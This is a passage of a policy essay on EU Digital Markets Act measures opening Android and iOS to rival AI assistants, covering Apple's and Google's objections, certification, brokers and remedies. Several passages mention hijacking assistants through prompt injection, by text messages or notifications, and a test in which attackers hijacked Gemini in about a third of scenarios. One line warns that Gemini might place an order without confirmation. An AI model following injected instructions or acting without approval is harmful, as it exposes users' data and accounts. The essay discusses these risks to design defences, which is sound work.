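Several of Apple's objections were to the April draft, which relied much more on consent. By Apple's account, the draft opened the most powerful features to all apps for all uses. Any vetting had to be done by neutral outsiders, apply equally to Google's own services and cover only apps from Google's store. Apple argued that users can't judge what they are agreeing to when several apps seek lasting access at once. It cited the study by Wu and colleagues, in which nearly everyone gave an agent some data it didn't need. It also pointed out that consent can't cover people like Ana, whose messages are on someone else's phone.

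These are good arguments against relying on consent alone, and the final decision partly addresses them. An ordinary game can no longer get screen automation just because its user taps "allow", and Google can suspend a harmful assistant. Apple made its June announcement before the Commission adopted these safeguards for Android. The Android decision doesn't bind Apple or guarantee it the same terms, but it shows that the Commission will accept safeguards beyond a consent screen between a rival assistant and the user's data.

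The change also conflicts with the Commission's earlier reasoning. In the 2025 Apple decision, it held that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It now gives Google some of that discretion over the features that matter most to a competing assistant. Wolters Kluwer's analysis suggests that the Commission may regard agents as a different kind of risk from headphones and watches. That explanation is plausible because an assistant, unlike a headset, may follow instructions in a stranger's text message.

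### Google's objections

Google objects even to the final measures. Two members of its Android security team, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), wrote in August that the measures undermine Android's basic security model by giving deep access to agents that users download. They accept the Commission's general aim of interoperability and describe it as consistent with Android's history as an open system.

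On 28 September, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part, in Case T-639/26 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Google argues that the decision would weaken privacy safeguards and create new security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google brought a second case against an order to share search data. Filing an action doesn't suspend a Commission decision, so the 2027 deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

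The security objection has force because an assistant with access to messages and apps is dangerous if someone hijacks it. This is equally true of Gemini, which Google warns might place an order without confirmation. The risk of hijacking therefore justifies firm limits on every agent, but it is a weak reason to allow only one company's agent. Google has a better argument about dishonest developers, because it knows who builds Gemini and what code it runs, while a downloaded assistant could come from a company set up to collect data. Certification directly addresses that difference.

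Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports. ITIF (2026), a US think tank, made a similar point about the draft, noting that Perplexity's assistant comes preloaded on Samsung phones with its own wake phrase. So a rival can get a wake phrase by making a deal with a manufacturer. Android is generally open, but the European Commission says that it denies voice activation to assistants that users install themselves and currently reserves Computer Control for Google's own services.

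### Why competition on phones matters

Scott Morton, a competition economist, makes the fullest case for intervening early. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. An assistant also improves as people use it, because its provider can learn from their requests. If Gemini alone can act across apps, it will attract more users and improve faster, even if a rival has a better model.

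She compares this with Google's search business. For years Google paid phone makers, browsers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. Authorities in Europe and the US spent more than a decade trying to fix this, largely without success. She argues that it would be easier to stop a monopoly from forming than to break one up.

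The comparison is persuasive about how default positions work, but it doesn't prove that the market for assistants will develop as search did. Scott Morton acknowledges that competition among AI companies is arguably stronger today than competition in search was in its early days. She expected the April draft to prevent a monopoly if the Commission finalised and enforced it as written, but the final version gives Google more control and more time.

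She also wants the Commission to examine the Gemini partnership that Apple and Google announced in January 2026. The two companies own the operating systems on nearly all European phones, so a close alliance between them could weaken the competition that Article 6(7) is meant to protect.

### If the owner's assistant bypasses the broker

If the broker checks only rival companies' agents, it still protects users from those agents, but not from a hijacked assistant that came with the phone. Most people are likely to try the preinstalled assistant first, and attackers gain the most from hijacking an agent that is exempt from the broker's checks.

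Exempting Siri AI from the Trusted System Agent also affects the broker's quality. If Siri AI had to use the broker, refused searches and slow replies would show up in Apple's own product, and Apple would have a strong reason to fix them. The same faults would make Siri AI look better by comparison if only its rivals used the broker. That gap could persist without deliberate sabotage if Apple gave other bugs priority.

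Apple argues that its own software deserves more trust than third-party apps. It says that the platform owner has a unique responsibility for the whole system and that its own components are continuously audited. This is a reasonable argument about the risk of malicious code. Checks built into Siri AI, instead of placed around it, might also make it safe. But outsiders can't verify that from Apple's audits of its own product, and no audit has made a language model immune to prompt injection.

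The owner's assistant should face the same limits as its rivals, though it doesn't need to use identical code at every step. If a rival can't search more than a week of messages without the user's approval, Siri AI and Gemini shouldn't be able to either. The broker should log all the assistants' actions in one place, where the user can find and revoke each assistant's access in the same way.

### Equal access with stricter checks

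A broker can treat competitors equally and still set stricter requirements for some assistants than for others. It can reasonably require more of an assistant whose provider keeps users' messages for months than of one whose provider deletes them at once. Any such rule has to depend on something an outsider can verify, and it has to apply to the owner's assistant too. Google's broker, for example, could have a rule for "assistants that store messages" but not one for "assistants not made by Google."

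Google's certification criteria, as Wolters Kluwer's analysis quotes them, are hard to verify. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities. Google could apply these criteria more strictly to strong competitors than to weak ones, and a rejected company would struggle to prove bias.

Measured tests would leave less to interpretation. Certifiers could run the same adaptive attacks against every assistant and set a maximum success rate, so Google would have to consider its own results. In DeepMind's experiment, which left out Google's external defences, attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios. If certifiers used that test and allowed no more than 10%, Gemini would fail along with its rivals. Google might then propose a test that counts the broker's protections as well as the model's resistance.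 Such a test would better measure the danger to users.

The Commission's description of the programme does not mention certification of Gemini. The April draft required Google's services to pass any verification that rivals had to pass. If the final terms drop that requirement, they would remove the simplest safeguard against unreasonable standards.

Prompts and warnings raise a similar problem. Apple complained that the Commission objects to recurring prompts, which Apple considers the minimum users need to remember what they have allowed. Scott Morton replies, in effect, that platforms have used burdensome warnings to defeat users' choices. The evidence on approval fatigue supports keeping prompts rare for every assistant. A regulator can check for bias by doing the same task with two assistants and counting the steps. On the Mac, where Article 6(7) doesn't apply, a rival's user has to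 click through red warnings to grant access that Siri AI has without them.

Suspension is harder to apply equally, because somebody has to act fast in an emergency. Google can see an attack spreading across phones before an outside body has met. But a wrongful suspension could ruin a small provider in days, and *Keeping the Gate* notes that Google's existing tools for disabling apps have a record of false alarms. When researchers reported that notifications could steer Gemini, Google patched the flaw. A rival with a comparable flaw should get a comparable chance to fix it. Suspension should be kept for attacks already under way, and an outside body should review each suspension within days.

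### What the owner learns about rivals

A broker has to inspect a request before approving it, so its owner could learn which assistants people use, for what and how often. For the flight errand, the owner could learn that a rival's user searched messages from Ana, looked up a flight and added an event. The owner of an intermediary that takes requests in ordinary language would learn still more, because a request may explain the user's purpose. Across millions of users, these requests would show the platform owner which of its competitors' features were worth copying.

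The broker doesn't have to send any of this to its owner. It can make its decisions and keep its logs on the phone, where only the user can read them. If it needs a larger model, it can use attested servers like those of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Article 6(2) of the DMA also bars gatekeepers from competing with business users by using non-public data those users generate on the gatekeeper's platform. That rule is much easier to enforce if the data never reaches the gatekeeper.

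Certifying rival assistants could reveal as much about them to the broker's owner as running the broker does. To show that its assistant is secure, a rival may have to describe its design, its defences and the features it plans to launch. If Google handles the application, the company that makes Gemini would see a competitor's plans. Google could keep its certification staff apart from its Gemini staff, but rivals would have to trust it to do so. It would be safer for rivals to send the documents only to an outside certifier, which would then tell Google whether the assistant passed.

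### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is a single interface that every assistant must use, including the owner's. This helps both security and competition, because any fault or unnecessary restriction also hurts the owner's product. Microsoft's preview comes close to this by running Copilot Actions under the same kind of agent account as other agents. The main drawback is that the owner must document and support every new function for competitors before its own assistant can use it. Apple argues that this lets competitors free-ride on years of investment and will discourage companies from introducing new features in the EU. Its handling of Siri AI makes that warning credible.

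A single documented interface is also easier to police, because anyone can call it and compare the results with Gemini's. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the draft Android measures often required Google to open particular programming interfaces, while the final measures more often require only an equivalent result. This gives Google more freedom to redesign its system, but the Commission will have to test how the system behaves to find out whether rivals have equal access.

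Such tests need numerical measures. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* points out that the draft measured rivals' access against Google's own services but set few numerical targets, whereas the 2025 Apple decision had specified speeds and delays for one Wi-Fi feature. For a broker, useful measures would include the share of identical tasks each assistant completes, the delay for each request, the number of prompts and the rate of refusals. Publishing these figures would let rivals and researchers spot problems, but the final decision lets Google keep most of its progress reports private unless the Commission asks for a non-confidential version.

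Srinivasan (2026), writing about US law, proposes a lighter rule of neutrality between assistants. Companies would publish how many of their distribution agreements are non-exclusive and how many qualified assistants have received access to data. They could charge for that access on fair terms. The rule would not dictate how interfaces look or require screens where users choose an assistant. It would cost less to administer than the EU's approach and would discourage investment less. It would also do less for a rival that needs to search messages or operate apps, because a non-exclusive agreement can still give Gemini better tools.

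Independent certification addresses a different problem, the platform owner's power to judge its competitors. Apple opposes taking vetting away from the owner, which it says "removes the referee from the pitch". But the owner has a stake in the outcome because it sells a competing assistant. Apple's stronger objection is that nobody would be clearly responsible if a certified assistant harmed someone. The rules could assign responsibility in advance by making the certifier answer for a careless assessment, the provider for what its assistant does and the platform owner for any failure to enforce the limits. Certifiers would have their own conflict of interest if the companies they assess pay them, and a demanding process favours large providers that can afford it.

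The most ambitious remedy is to have an organisation other than the operating system's owner write the broker and control its updates. Publishing the broker's source code instead would let outsiders inspect the rules it enforces, but the owner would still decide which version ran on people's phones. Even a separately controlled broker would run on an operating system that the owner could change, so the owner could bypass it or slow it down. The two organisations would also have to coordinate urgent security fixes, which could leave phones exposed for longer.

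Dividing the work seems more practical. The platform owner would build and run the code that checks requests, since no one else can make it hard to bypass. An outside body that includes rivals and security researchers would set the eligibility tests, approve the certifiers and hear appeals. The owner's assistant would take the same tests as rival assistants and use the same interface wherever they compete. The Android decision has some of these elements, but it leaves Google to write the terms, approve the certifiers and appoint the appeals body. Google's draft terms are due on 1 February 2027, and the consultation on them will be the first chance for rivals and the Commission to press for changes.
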